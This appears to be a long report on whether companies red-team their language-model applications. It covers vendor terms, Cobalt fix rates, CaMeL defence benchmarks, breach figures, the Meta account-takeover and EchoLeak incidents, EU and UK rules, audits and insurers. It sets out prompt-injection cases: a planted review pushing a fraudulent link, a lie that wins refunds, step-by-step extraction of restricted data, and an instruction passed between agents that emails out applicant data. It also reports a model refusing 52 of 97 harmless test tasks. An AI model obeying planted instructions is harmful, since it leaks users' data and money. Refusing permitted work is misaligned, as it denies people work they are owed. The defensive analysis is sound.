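OpenAI doesn't define "unsolicited" in the policy. It advises developers to test whether prompt injections can redirect their applications, so it would be strange if the policy banned such tests. But its business agreement also forbids customers to bypass "protective measures or safety mitigations", and those who do can be liable for OpenAI's indirect losses. A lawyer who reads only the policy and the agreement might reasonably refuse to allow the tests.

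Anthropic's exception applies only to the part of the policy it appears in, which covers breaking into computers and networks. The restriction on jailbreaking and prompt injection is in a later part, on abuse of Anthropic's platform. A test that persuades the chatbot to issue a £400 refund probably doesn't produce a "harmful output" in the intended sense, but the policy is unclear on this.

The model developer's reaction depends heavily on what the retailer tests. It has little reason to object to tests involving lies about the refund window, but good reason to object to requests for help with a nerve agent. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that OpenAI may return an error and email a warning if an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. The company currently focuses on suspicious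 activity in biology and chemistry, so a refund test is unlikely to lead to a loss of access, though a downloaded set of jailbreaks might.

The retailer would lose little by leaving out the weapons questions, because the model developer already tests for those. It could also ask the developer for written permission, describing the test copy and the attacks it plans to use. A customer of OpenRouter has to ask for permission, and risks a ban from the whole platform if it doesn't. Waiting five days is a small problem before an annual test, but it would be a serious one for a team that wants to rerun its attacks after every prompt edit. That team should ask for approval that covers repeated tests.

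Terms of use probably do little to prevent testing at most companies. They could matter more for small deployers that buy through resellers and have no lawyer to ask. Pentera's survey didn't include contracts or terms of use in its list of barriers, so it can't show how often they stop a test.

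## Does finding a flaw lead to a fix?

Finding a flaw often doesn't lead to a fix. Customers of the penetration-testing company Cobalt fix fewer than half of the serious flaws that testers find in their language-model applications. Part of the reason is technical. A programmer can fix a bug in the retailer's refund function and expect it to stay fixed, but nobody at the retailer can fix the model's tendency to act on a customer's story about head office. If tests mostly found tendencies like that, a manager could reasonably question whether they were worth paying for.

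### What Cobalt's customers fix

In Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), 32% of the findings from tests of language-model applications were serious, meaning high or critical risk. Customers had resolved only 21% of these, compared with 69% of serious findings across all of Cobalt's penetration tests, according to its *The LLM Security Blind Spot*.

The newer figures are better. According to Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026), customers have resolved 38.4% of the serious findings, though this is still the lowest rate for any type of test.

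| | 2025 figures | 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model findings that were serious | 32% | 32% |
| Serious language-model findings that customers resolved | 21% | 38% |
| Resolution rate for comparison | 69% (all penetration tests) | 77% (programming interfaces) |
| Time to resolve a serious language-model finding | 19 days | 36 days |

Cobalt sells these tests and gains if companies worry about language models. But a low resolution rate could put buyers off testing, since they might conclude that most of the flaws the tests find will go unfixed.

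Some of the difference between 21% and 69% may come from the age of the findings. Cobalt began testing language models in 2022, while its other records go back to 2017, so owners of ordinary software have had longer to fix flaws. Still, when customers did fix a serious language-model flaw, they took only 19 days on average, which suggests that they fixed the easy flaws quickly and left the rest.

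Cobalt sees the rise in repair time from 19 to 36 days as a sign that customers have started fixing harder flaws, such as those that need a new design or a supplier's help. The figure could also have risen because more time has passed, since slow repairs are counted only once they are finished. The two figures may not be comparable, because Cobalt called the 19 days a mean and the 36 days a median.

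According to TechIntelPro's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in Last Year* (2026), Gunter Ollmann, Cobalt's chief technology officer, blames the low resolution rate largely on problems inside the models, which customers often can't fix. This doesn't fit the 2025 figures well. SQL injection was the most common finding in the 2024 tests, at 19.4%, while prompt injection made up 11.5%. Even if every prompt injection had been serious and none had been fixed, these flaws would have made up only about 36% of the serious findings, and customers would have fixed only about a third of the rest.

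Ollmann's explanation fits the 2026 figures better. Prompt injection made up 37.6% of findings, and 34.4% of those were serious, so it accounted for about 40% of all serious findings. If customers fixed none of the serious prompt injection findings, they must have fixed about 64% of the other serious ones, which isn't far below the 77% for programming interfaces. Ollmann could therefore be right, but settling the question would require a separate resolution rate for prompt injection.

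These rates are probably based on small samples. Cobalt's 2026 percentages are consistent with a total of about 400 findings, roughly 130 of them serious, so fixing a dozen more serious findings would raise their resolution rate by nine points.

Some customers leave a flaw open on purpose. Cobalt describes companies that accept a risk because they want to release the product and don't expect the flaw to cause a major breach, a fine or bad publicity. This is sensible for a minor flaw, such as a chatbot that will write poems for strangers. The resolution rate also depends on what counts as resolved. If the retailer limits refunds but its chatbot still accepts the lie, one tester might close the finding and another might leave it open.

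Across all kinds of software, repair speed seems to depend more on the organisation than on the flaws found. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), which analyses more than 16,500 Cobalt tests, found that the fastest organisations resolve half of their high-risk findings within 10 days, while the slowest tenth take 249 days, even though both groups start with a similar share of serious flaws. Top executives may not notice the delay. 57% of them said their organisation consistently meets its repair deadlines, compared with 15% of practitioners.

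### Why a prompt injection is hard to patch

Suppose a test of the retailer's chatbot finds two flaws. The lookup tool accepts any order number, so a customer can get a stranger's address. The chatbot also grants an undeserved refund in 3 of 50 runs when the customer says head office has extended the refund window.

A programmer can fix the lookup tool by making it check that the order belongs to the logged-in account. The check works no matter how the customer words the request, and it will still work if the retailer changes models.

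The retailer can't retrain the model to reject the head office story. It can add a sentence to the system prompt, buy a filter or wait for a better model. Any of these might lower the rate from 3 in 50, but the customer can then try a story about a manager or cite a returns page that doesn't exist.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection, but it still did damage for many years. It is nearly 30 years old, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. Programmers adopted better defaults only after a decade of leaks. David C fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches and may never be fixed.

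David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C argues that they can't remove it from a language model. A deployer should therefore limit the damage a confused model can do. If the remaining risk is still too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

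A fix also helps only where someone applies it. David C says SQL injection is now rare in websites, but it was the most common flaw in Cobalt's 2024 tests of language-model applications.

A fix in the system prompt may also stop working when the model changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites evidence that providers' silent updates often make existing prompts less effective, and points out that release notes rarely list such regressions. It recommends regression tests for each kind of risk and a review whenever results fall below a set limit.

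Upgrades usually help in the long run. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of code written by language models, found that the gap between working code and secure code had narrowed in every model family by its newest version. But a single upgrade could widen the gap, so the study advises rerunning security checks after each one. The retailer's 3 in 50 also came from one model with one prompt, and could rise or fall with the next upgrade.

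Some researchers think models can have something like a patch. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) trained a short prefix that is added before a model's input to make it behave more like a safer model. For Llama 2, the prefix added only 0.003% more parameters, the values a model learns in training. It improved safety about as much as switching to a model with stronger safety training.

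A retailer that runs an open model could try adding a trained prefix, but one that buys access to a closed model normally can't. The experiments covered toxicity, bias and harmful requests, so they don't show whether a prefix would stop a chatbot from accepting a lie about refunds.

### Is automated red teaming oversold?

Schulhoff argues that security companies have built a business on flaws that nobody can patch. Schulhoff imagines a typical sale in which a vendor runs an automated attack tool against a company's models and shows the security chief that the models can produce hate speech or bad advice. The vendor then sells the alarmed chief a filter, which a determined attacker can also beat.

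Schulhoff objects to the attack tool because it always succeeds. Every current language model is vulnerable to some prompts, so the tool will find thousands of such prompts for any customer. The report is worth little if the retailer could have predicted its conclusion before the test. Schulhoff says "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain," contrasting language models with ordinary software.

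Part of the argument rests on the number of possible prompts, which Schulhoff puts at one followed by a million zeros for a model like GPT-5. A filter that blocks 99% of attacks could therefore still leave more than anyone could ever test. But nearly all of those prompts are gibberish. The retailer needs to know how long a dishonest customer would take to find a prompt that works, and the UK AISI's tests suggest this can range from minutes to hours.

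Security teams have almost the opposite complaint about automated tools. In the survey Cobalt reports, 78% said that purely automated scanners had missed critical flaws. Only 9% were open to fully autonomous penetration tests, down 20 percentage points from a year earlier. These results favour Cobalt, which sells tests done by people. Still, both complaints can be true, because a tool could find a thousand prompts that make the chatbot rude without ever trying another customer's order number.

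Schulhoff also thinks prompt injection isn't a concern for most deployments. A chatbot without tools can't give users anything harmful that they couldn't get directly from the underlying model. Schulhoff says the same of chatbots that retrieve documents, as long as the company has set the right permissions.

This argument is convincing when the attacker is the user, but less so for the planted kettle review, where the victim is a customer who only asked about a kettle. The chatbot can send that customer to a fraudulent page without using any tools.

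The best reply to Schulhoff's criticism of red teaming is in the same essay, where Schulhoff advises companies to red-team the systems they deploy and focus entirely on the layer between the model and the other software. A tester can assume that someone will eventually persuade the model to misbehave, then find out what it could do.

For example, testers might tell the retailer that they persuaded the chatbot to give an improper refund in 3 of 50 runs. It would be more useful if they added that the chatbot refunded £400 for a £40 kettle because the refund function accepts any amount, since a programmer could start fixing that the same afternoon.

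In Schulhoff's account of Perplexity's Comet browser, researchers reported a prompt injection, the company announced a patch, and the attack still worked. The same thing happened after a second report. By contrast, the developer of the most popular plugin in Kaya and colleagues' study moved the conversation history to its own servers, which stopped visitors from editing it regardless of how the model behaved.

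### What the retailer can fix in code

The retailer can respond to many findings by removing a permission or adding a check:

| What the test found | Change to the software | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The lookup tool reveals a stranger's address | The tool returns only the logged-in customer's orders | A thief with a customer's password sees that customer's orders |
| The chatbot refunds £400 for a £40 kettle | The refund function takes the price from the order record | A customer gets £40 back for a kettle that works |
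| The chatbot refunds an old kettle | The refund function checks the date, and an employee approves exceptions | The employee believes the customer's story |
| A planted review makes the chatbot send a fraudulent link | The software removes links to outside websites from replies | The chatbot repeats a false claim from the review |

Cobalt recommended similar changes after several of its own tests. In one, testers got a fraud detection application to reveal personal data and the names of database tables. The fix included limiting the model to the data it needed. In another, a financial analysis tool refused direct requests for restricted data but disclosed it when the tester worked up to the request in small steps. Cobalt recommended tighter sandboxing and narrower permissions for the tools the application used.

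A third case was harder to fix. Testers got an AI tutor for schoolchildren to discuss human reproduction, which was unsuitable for its pupils. The harm was in what the tutor wrote, so the company couldn't prevent it by removing a permission. Cobalt recommended stricter input checks, better filtering of replies and a stronger system prompt, but an attacker may get past all of these.

The approval step is reliable only if employees aren't overloaded, as Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues also warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025). Suppose the retailer receives 400 refund requests a day, and 360 of them are for items under £50, bought within thirty days, by customers who have had no other refund that year. The software could pay those automatically and send the other 40 to an employee, who would need two hours to review them at three minutes each.

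The employee should see the order record and the customer's messages, because a customer who misled the chatbot may also have influenced its summary. With these rules, a dishonest customer could get at most £50 a year from each account without an employee looking at the request.

### Separating untrusted text from decisions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs for agents, based on the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it. They apply the designs to ten examples, including a furniture retailer's chatbot that handles returns and cancellations.

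In the strictest design for this chatbot, the model only matches the customer's message to a list of approved requests. The software then carries out the request and shows the customer the result. The model never reads the result, so nothing planted in it can influence the model. The drawback is that customers get no help with reasonable requests that aren't on the list.

A looser design lets the model write the reply but first deletes the customer's message from its input. The model receives only a cleaned-up version of the request and the result, so the original message can't change how it presents them.

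The furniture example assumes that the chatbot doesn't read product reviews. For a separate tool that recommends products, the researchers suggest having a model read each review separately and fill in fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". The software then adds up the results.

If our retailer did this, the planted kettle review could still give the kettle a false rating, but so could any fake review. It couldn't pass on a fraudulent link, because no category has room for one. But a customer couldn't find out whether other buyers had trouble with the lid unless the retailer had included a category for lids.

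CaMeL, a design by researchers from Google and ETH Zurich, is more flexible. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its main parts. Suppose a customer writes, "If the reviews say my new kettle is noisy, start a return." The chatbot would work like this:

1. A "privileged" model reads the customer's request, but no reviews, and writes a short program. The program fetches the reviews, asks whether they call the kettle noisy, and starts a return if the answer is yes.
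2. A separate piece of software, called an interpreter, runs the program.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the reviews and answers the question. It can't use any tools.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from, and checks it against the retailer's security rules before each tool call.

A review that tells the chatbot to refund £400 has no effect, because the program contains no step for that. But a review could trick the quarantined model into answering "yes" when the kettle is quiet, and the program would then start an unnecessary return. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering, because the attacker chooses between paths that the program already contains.

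CaMeL alone would not solve two of the retailer's other problems. If a customer asks for a summary of the reviews, the quarantined model might include the fraudulent link, so the retailer would still need a rule about links. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, but some of the retailer's users lie about refunds, so the refund function has to check the date and price whichever design the retailer chooses.

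### How much usefulness does CaMeL cost?

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models. Its benchmark adapts AgentDojo's simulated tasks for teams of agents, in which a main agent delegates to more specialised ones. The paper tested each model on 949 combinations of a task and an attack, and separately measured how many of 97 tasks the model completed without an attack.

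| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 87% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 28% | 13% |

On average, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-4.1 benefited most but completed only about half as many tasks as before. GPT-5.5 lost 13 points of usefulness with no measurable security gain, because none of the attacks had worked on it without CaMeL. However, the tests used a fixed set of attacks, and the researchers note that people who adapt their attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large competition.

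Fable 5's results are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because they looked like a security test. On the other 45 tasks, its success rate fell only from 91% to 84%.

On a second benchmark, about managing industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models.

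Most of the failures happened because the privileged model has to write its program before it reads any data. Suppose a customer asks the chatbot to return a kettle, and the order record shows that the kettle came in a set with a toaster. An ordinary agent can ask whether the customer wants to return both. A CaMeL agent can do this only if its program already handles items sold in sets.

This is also why CaMeL seemed to lose less performance in earlier tests. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL kept "comparable task performance" on AgentDojo. But Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such changes, and CaMeL's usefulness dropped severely.

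The tasks also contained helpful instructions from outside sources, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. The filters ProtectAI and PIGuard did not reliably distinguish these from attacks, and agents using them completed almost no tasks. Li and colleagues tested ten defences and concluded that nearly all were too insecure or too restrictive for real use.

CaMeL also has large drawbacks for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Foerster and colleagues' adaptation for these agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Its programs needed about 41 tool calls, compared with five in AgentDojo, because the planner had to allow for many screens that might never appear. Attackers could still steer the agent, for example by disguising an advertisement as a request to accept cookies.

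The retailer's chatbot would probably lose less than most of these agents, because support requests are fairly predictable. But the retailer can't be sure without running its own customers' requests through both versions.

Even a secure design needs testing once it is part of a larger system. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outsider. The main agent copied the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email.

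Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their benchmark worked this way. The researchers then changed the software so that agents pass instructions and data to each other separately, and after that, no attacks succeeded. The change lowered task success on the industrial benchmark by a further 3.2 points.

### Do tested deployments have fewer incidents?

Nobody seems to have compared incidents at deployers that test with incidents at similar deployers that don't, so the evidence that testing prevents losses is indirect. Tests do find dangerous permissions, which developers can remove in code, but no study shows how often a real attacker would have used them.

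Cobalt's surveys and test records come closest to providing the necessary data. According to TechIntelPro, one in five organisations in the 2026 survey reported a security incident involving a language model in the past year. Another 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer, so the true share could be much higher.

Cobalt attributes 44% of these incidents to employees who used AI without approval, for example by pasting confidential data into a public chatbot. Even perfect testing of a company's own products, such as the retailer's support chatbot, wouldn't have prevented them.

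Cyentia Institute found that organisations with a continuous testing programme were 4.5 times as likely to resolve critical findings within three days as those that tested only occasionally or to satisfy a rule. This doesn't show that continuous testing caused the faster repairs, because a company that can afford it can probably also afford more programmers.

Simply comparing incident rates at companies that test and companies that don't could make testing look harmful. Companies with the most valuable data have the most reason to test, but they also attract the most attacks. They may also keep better records, while a small firm with no logs could lose money to someone who tricked its chatbot and never find out.

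A fairer study would offer free tests and help with repairs to a randomly chosen half of a group of deployers, then count incidents in both halves for a year. If 20% of the untested deployers had an incident and testing cut that to 10%, about 200 deployers in each half would usually be enough to detect the difference. The researchers would have to install the same logging at every deployer, because the tested deployers might otherwise notice more of their incidents.

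## Do losses, laws, insurers or customers push deployers to test?

Outside pressure on deployers to attack their own systems is mostly weak. The EU's AI Act mentions adversarial testing only in its rules for the most capable models. An auditor can often pass a company that has a filter and a written policy. Reported losses are at least as strong a reason for ordinary security work as for red teaming. Insurers may be the exception, since 44% of the executives in Pentera's survey said their insurers required proof of penetration testing of AI.

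### What breached companies report

IBM (2026) sponsors a yearly study of data breach costs, for which the Ponemon Institute collects the data. The latest edition covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach aimed at an AI model or application. The two most common causes, at 27% each, were compromised programming interfaces, applications or plug-ins, and misconfigured cloud services that ran the AI.

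The 20% is a share of the organisations in the study, all of which had already had a breach, and not of organisations in general. If a quarter of all organisations have a breach in a given period, for example, 20% of those would be 5% of the total. IBM's announcement leads with a different figure, that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled". In those breaches the attackers used AI, mostly for deepfake impersonation and malware, whether or not they were attacking an AI system.

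The causes of these breaches are the best argument for treating generic security as a reasonable priority. If the retailer's security team has one free week, it might prevent a more likely loss by fixing cloud settings and replacing exposed keys than by testing its AI with invented stories about kettles. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) similarly concludes that many of the breaches came from weaknesses in companies' wider systems, not from flaws in a particular model. Incident rates were similar for open-source models and AI bought from vendors, so buying from a vendor doesn't seem to have protected companies much.

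Limiting who and what can use an AI system looks especially valuable. Of the organisations with an AI breach, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that four in ten organisations in the study limited access to their AI systems. If both figures use the same definition of access control, about 30% of organisations without such limits had an AI breach, compared with about 4% of those with them.

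That sevenfold difference probably overstates what access controls achieve. A company that has just lost data through a chatbot is unlikely to call its controls proper, even if it would have a month earlier. IBM also sells software for controlling access to data. But the difference is large enough that some of it is probably real.

### What the loss figures leave out

An incident can result from both an ordinary software flaw and prompt injection. Suppose a planted review makes a retailer's chatbot look up a stranger's order and reveal the address. Investigators could correctly blame either the unsafe lookup function or prompt injection.

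IBM reports that breaches involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. Those involving model inversion, in which an attacker works out a model's training data from its replies, cost an average of $6.07 million. Only about 120 organisations in the study had an AI breach, so the average for each attack type may come from a few dozen cases at most.

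Some companies don't know whether they have had an AI breach. Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline* cites IBM's 2025 report, in which 13% of organisations reported a breach of AI models or applications and another 8% were unsure. A company without logs might also have been breached without suspecting it.

The increase from 13% to more than 20% in a year may partly reflect wider use of AI, but it still means a deployer can't assume next year's losses will look like last year's, particularly if its chatbot has gained new tools. According to IBM, agents often have elevated privileges, and fewer than half of organisations actively secure "non-human identities", the accounts and credentials that software uses to act. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools to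 attack AI agents this way. When OWASP checked its list against past incidents, prompt injection was too rare to qualify on the raw counts, but that could change quickly once criminals can buy or copy a working tool.

Losses may lead victims to spend more on AI security. More than half of the breached organisations planned to invest in AI security and governance tools, which IBM describes as an 88% increase on the previous year. That would put the earlier share at under a third. The money could go on filters, access controls or software that inventories AI systems, and the figure doesn't show how much will pay for tests.

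News may have influenced budgets more than the breaches did. In the main study, 64% of organisations planned to spend more on security after their breach. When Ponemon surveyed the same organisations again in May 2026, 85% of the 456 that replied planned to spend more after learning what the newest AI models could do in cyber attacks. The two groups weren't identical, and the second survey followed months of publicity about models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Still, a security manager may find it easier to get money for a red-team exercise after alarming news about AI than after a small loss.

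### The support assistant that gave away Instagram accounts

In March 2026, Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could reset passwords. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that the company designed it to replace human support agents for routine account recovery. Attackers asked the assistant to link their own email addresses to other people's accounts, and when it did, they reset the passwords and took over the accounts.

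The compromised accounts included the Obama White House's dormant Instagram account, where the attackers posted AI-generated images, and the account of a senior member of the US Space Force. According to SecurityWeek, attackers reportedly sold many of the well-known accounts.

Meta reported 20,225 people affected, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The breach began on 17 April, and Meta discovered it more than six weeks later, on 31 May. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, calls that state's count of 37 an upper bound, because some of the people who reset their passwords may have been the accounts' real owners. If Meta counted the same way everywhere, 20,225 is also an upper bound. Owners who had turned on two-factor authentication kept their accounts.

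Meta says the AI tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in separate code that should have checked whether the email address belonged to the account. Willison (2026), who thinks the attack hardly counts as prompt injection, blames the design and advises companies not to connect a support bot to anything that allows an account takeover in one step. The two explanations lead to much the same repair. Meta switched the tool off on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the reset links and promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool.

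A survey like IBM's would probably count this as an application weakness, and so as evidence for ordinary security. But a filter or web firewall would probably not have stopped a polite request for help with an account. A tester could have found the flaw with one message if the test plan had started with the rule that nobody can reset the password of an account they don't own. An ordinary penetration tester who thought to ask the assistant would have found it too. In its letter, Meta doesn't say whether anyone tried this before the launch.

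The case also postdates IBM's figures, which end in February 2026, the month before the assistant appeared. It shows how much damage one new permission can allow. An older support chatbot that only explained how to reset a password could have received the same message without giving anything away.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can use a user's work emails and files. In 2025 the company Aim Security found a flaw in it, called EchoLeak, that could have let an attacker obtain sensitive information without the user clicking on anything. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft classified the flaw as critical. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

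Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw and said that nobody had exploited it, so it caused no known losses. If researchers had found it a year later, attackers might have exploited it first and caused large losses. A company that looks only at losses will therefore undervalue testing, because successful tests prevent the losses that would have shown they were needed.

EchoLeak is weaker evidence that Microsoft's customers should have run tests themselves. They couldn't have repaired Copilot, and Microsoft told them they didn't need to do anything. A customer might have discovered the flaw and limited which files Copilot could read, but finding it took a specialist firm. Microsoft has its own AI red team, yet outsiders found the flaw first, or at least reported it first. Only the retailer can change its chatbot's refund and lookup functions, so it is in the same position as Microsoft.

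### Which laws name adversarial testing?

The EU's AI Act requires testing, but only from a small number of model developers. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable or widely used that they could cause serious harm across the EU. Since 2 August 2025, providers of these models have had to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model".

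The retailer doesn't take on that duty by building a chatbot on such a model. Even a company that trains a model further on its own data doesn't automatically become a model provider, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The tests that Article 55 requires are for systemic risks, such as a model giving help with weapons, so a model developer could meet the requirement in full without testing how a chatbot handles refunds.

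For AI systems, as opposed to models, the Act's strictest security duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit assessment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their developers must also take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model fail, but the article doesn't name adversarial testing.

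But it would be hard to show that a system resists attack without attacking it. A checklist in *Article 15*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes completed robustness test reports among the evidence of compliance. Article 9 of the Act requires companies to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, but does not require those tests to include attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55, so companies and regulators may disagree about how much testing is enough.

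Deployers have more time to prepare than they expected. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), this amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as one that screens job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety rules.

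The Act uses "deployer" for an organisation that uses an AI system. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* quotes the definition of a "provider" as an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The retailer would therefore be the provider of its own chatbot.

If the retailer also buys a finished AI tool for ranking job applicants, it is a deployer under the Act, and its main security-related duty under Article 26 is to follow the supplier's instructions for use. If it builds the tool itself on a bought model, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to meet Article 15 from December 2027. Neither article applies to its support chatbot, because the chatbot isn't in a high-risk field.

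### Rules that reach an ordinary chatbot

The older law on personal data is more relevant to the retailer than most of the AI Act. Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept after leaving the EU, requires anyone who handles personal data to protect it appropriately. The measures it lists include a process for regularly testing whether the protection works. The regulation doesn't mention prompt injection, and organisations must judge for themselves what is appropriate. But a retailer whose chatbot gave customers' addresses to anyone with an order number would struggle to explain why it had never tested for this. Article 32 gives the retailer no reason to test the refund limit, because an undeserved refund doesn't expose personal data.

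The British government also published a code of practice on the cyber security of AI in January 2025. Unusually, it covers organisations that deploy AI as well as those that create it. Under the code, both should carry out security testing, including before a system goes live, and it recommends using independent testers with relevant skills. ETSI, a European standards body, has based a technical standard on it. But the code is voluntary, and there's little sign that it changed much in its first year. In a government survey that started in August 2025, most businesses using or considering AI still had no security practices for it.

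In the United States, NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI suggests red teaming against prompt injection among many other measures, but companies don't have to follow it. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is compulsory for federal agencies, and many companies follow it by choice. It includes controls for penetration testing and red-team exercises, but it wasn't written for language models. NIST began work on additions for AI systems in 2025.

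| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires or suggests | Applies to the support chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Adversarial testing of the model, by name | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Companies that build high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Resilience to attack | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems, on the same dates | Following the supplier's instructions | No |
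| GDPR, Article 32 | Anyone who handles personal data | Regular testing of security measures, as appropriate | Yes, for customers' data |
| UK code of practice | Nobody (voluntary) | Security testing, ideally by independent testers | If the retailer adopts it |
| NIST generative AI profile | Nobody (voluntary) | Red teaming, including for prompt injection | If the retailer adopts it |
| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal agencies | Penetration testing for high-impact systems | If the retailer adopts it |

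The most specific duty in this table applies to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have red teams. The rules for ordinary deployers are either voluntary or let them choose their own tests. A retailer could reasonably decide that its annual penetration test satisfies Article 32, and a regulator might not dispute that for years.

### What does an auditor ask to see?

Business customers often want a certificate or an auditor's report before they buy software. ISO 27001 and SOC 2 are the usual ones for security, and ISO 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI.

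ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and SOC 2 all leave many choices to the company. For ISO 27001, a company assesses its own risks, chooses controls to reduce them and gives reasons for leaving out any control on the standard's list. The auditor checks that this process exists and that staff follow it. ISO 42001 is similar, so an auditor would expect an AI policy, named responsibilities, assessments of risks and impacts, and records of how the company checks its systems. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on whether the company's controls meet a set of general criteria. In the more demanding version, the accountant also checks that the controls worked over a period of months.

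What the auditor asks for therefore depends on what the retailer has promised to do:

| The retailer's control | Evidence an auditor might request | Would the evidence reveal a £400 refund for a £40 kettle? |
|---|---|---|
| A filter checks every message to the chatbot | The filter's settings and a log of blocked messages | No |
| A manager approves each change to the system prompt | A sample of changes, with the approvals | No |
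| Staff run a written list of attacks after each change | The list, the results and the dates of the changes | Yes, if the list includes refunds |

A filter and a policy can be enough to satisfy the first two controls. An auditor can accept this without being negligent, because the job is to check the company's controls against the standard, which doesn't require an attack on the chatbot. But much depends on the auditor. One who knows the OWASP list could ask why the retailer's risk assessment leaves out prompt injection. ISO 27001 also has a control for security testing during development, and the auditor could ask how the retailer applied it to the chatbot.

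*AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Jannawar, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Washington, is more critical. It describes a "categorical mismatch" between these frameworks and language models, since SOC 2 has no control for prompt injection, ISO 27001 has no annex on poisoned context and SP 800-53 has no baseline for manipulated tokens. The frameworks do not name these attacks, but general frameworks rarely name individual attacks, and a company can use a broad control on testing to cover a new one. The real weakness is that nothing forces companies to use the control this way.

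Jannawar also built a tool that could give auditors something to inspect. It sends an application 279 attack prompts, each linked to one of six entries on the OWASP list, and a language model judges the replies. Two security professionals checked 91 of the judgments, and the thesis reports 94.5% agreement. None of the disagreements was between a clear success and a clear failure.

The experiments also show how a fixed list of attack prompts could lead an auditor to approve a vulnerable system. Jannawar's hardened test system resisted every prompt in the library. A second program then took the prompts that came closest to working, altered them and tried again. It got through in three to five rounds on all three systems tested, including the hardened one.

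It is less clear how serious those failures were. The largest part of the program's score, 30%, was for replies that didn't refuse, and another 25% was for leaked information. A chatbot could get a high score by continuing the conversation without doing any harm. Jannawar also designed all three target systems, so a real product might resist for longer or fail sooner.

### Insurers

Insurers have a direct interest in testing because they pay for some of the losses. Pentera asked the 300 executives it surveyed whether their cyber insurer required proof of penetration testing for their AI systems. Forty-four per cent said yes, 52% said no and 4% weren't sure.

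Pentera's report concludes from this that 44% of insurance providers require such proof, but the survey can't show that because it counted policyholders. If one large insurer covered all the companies that answered yes, the share of insurers with the requirement could be tiny.

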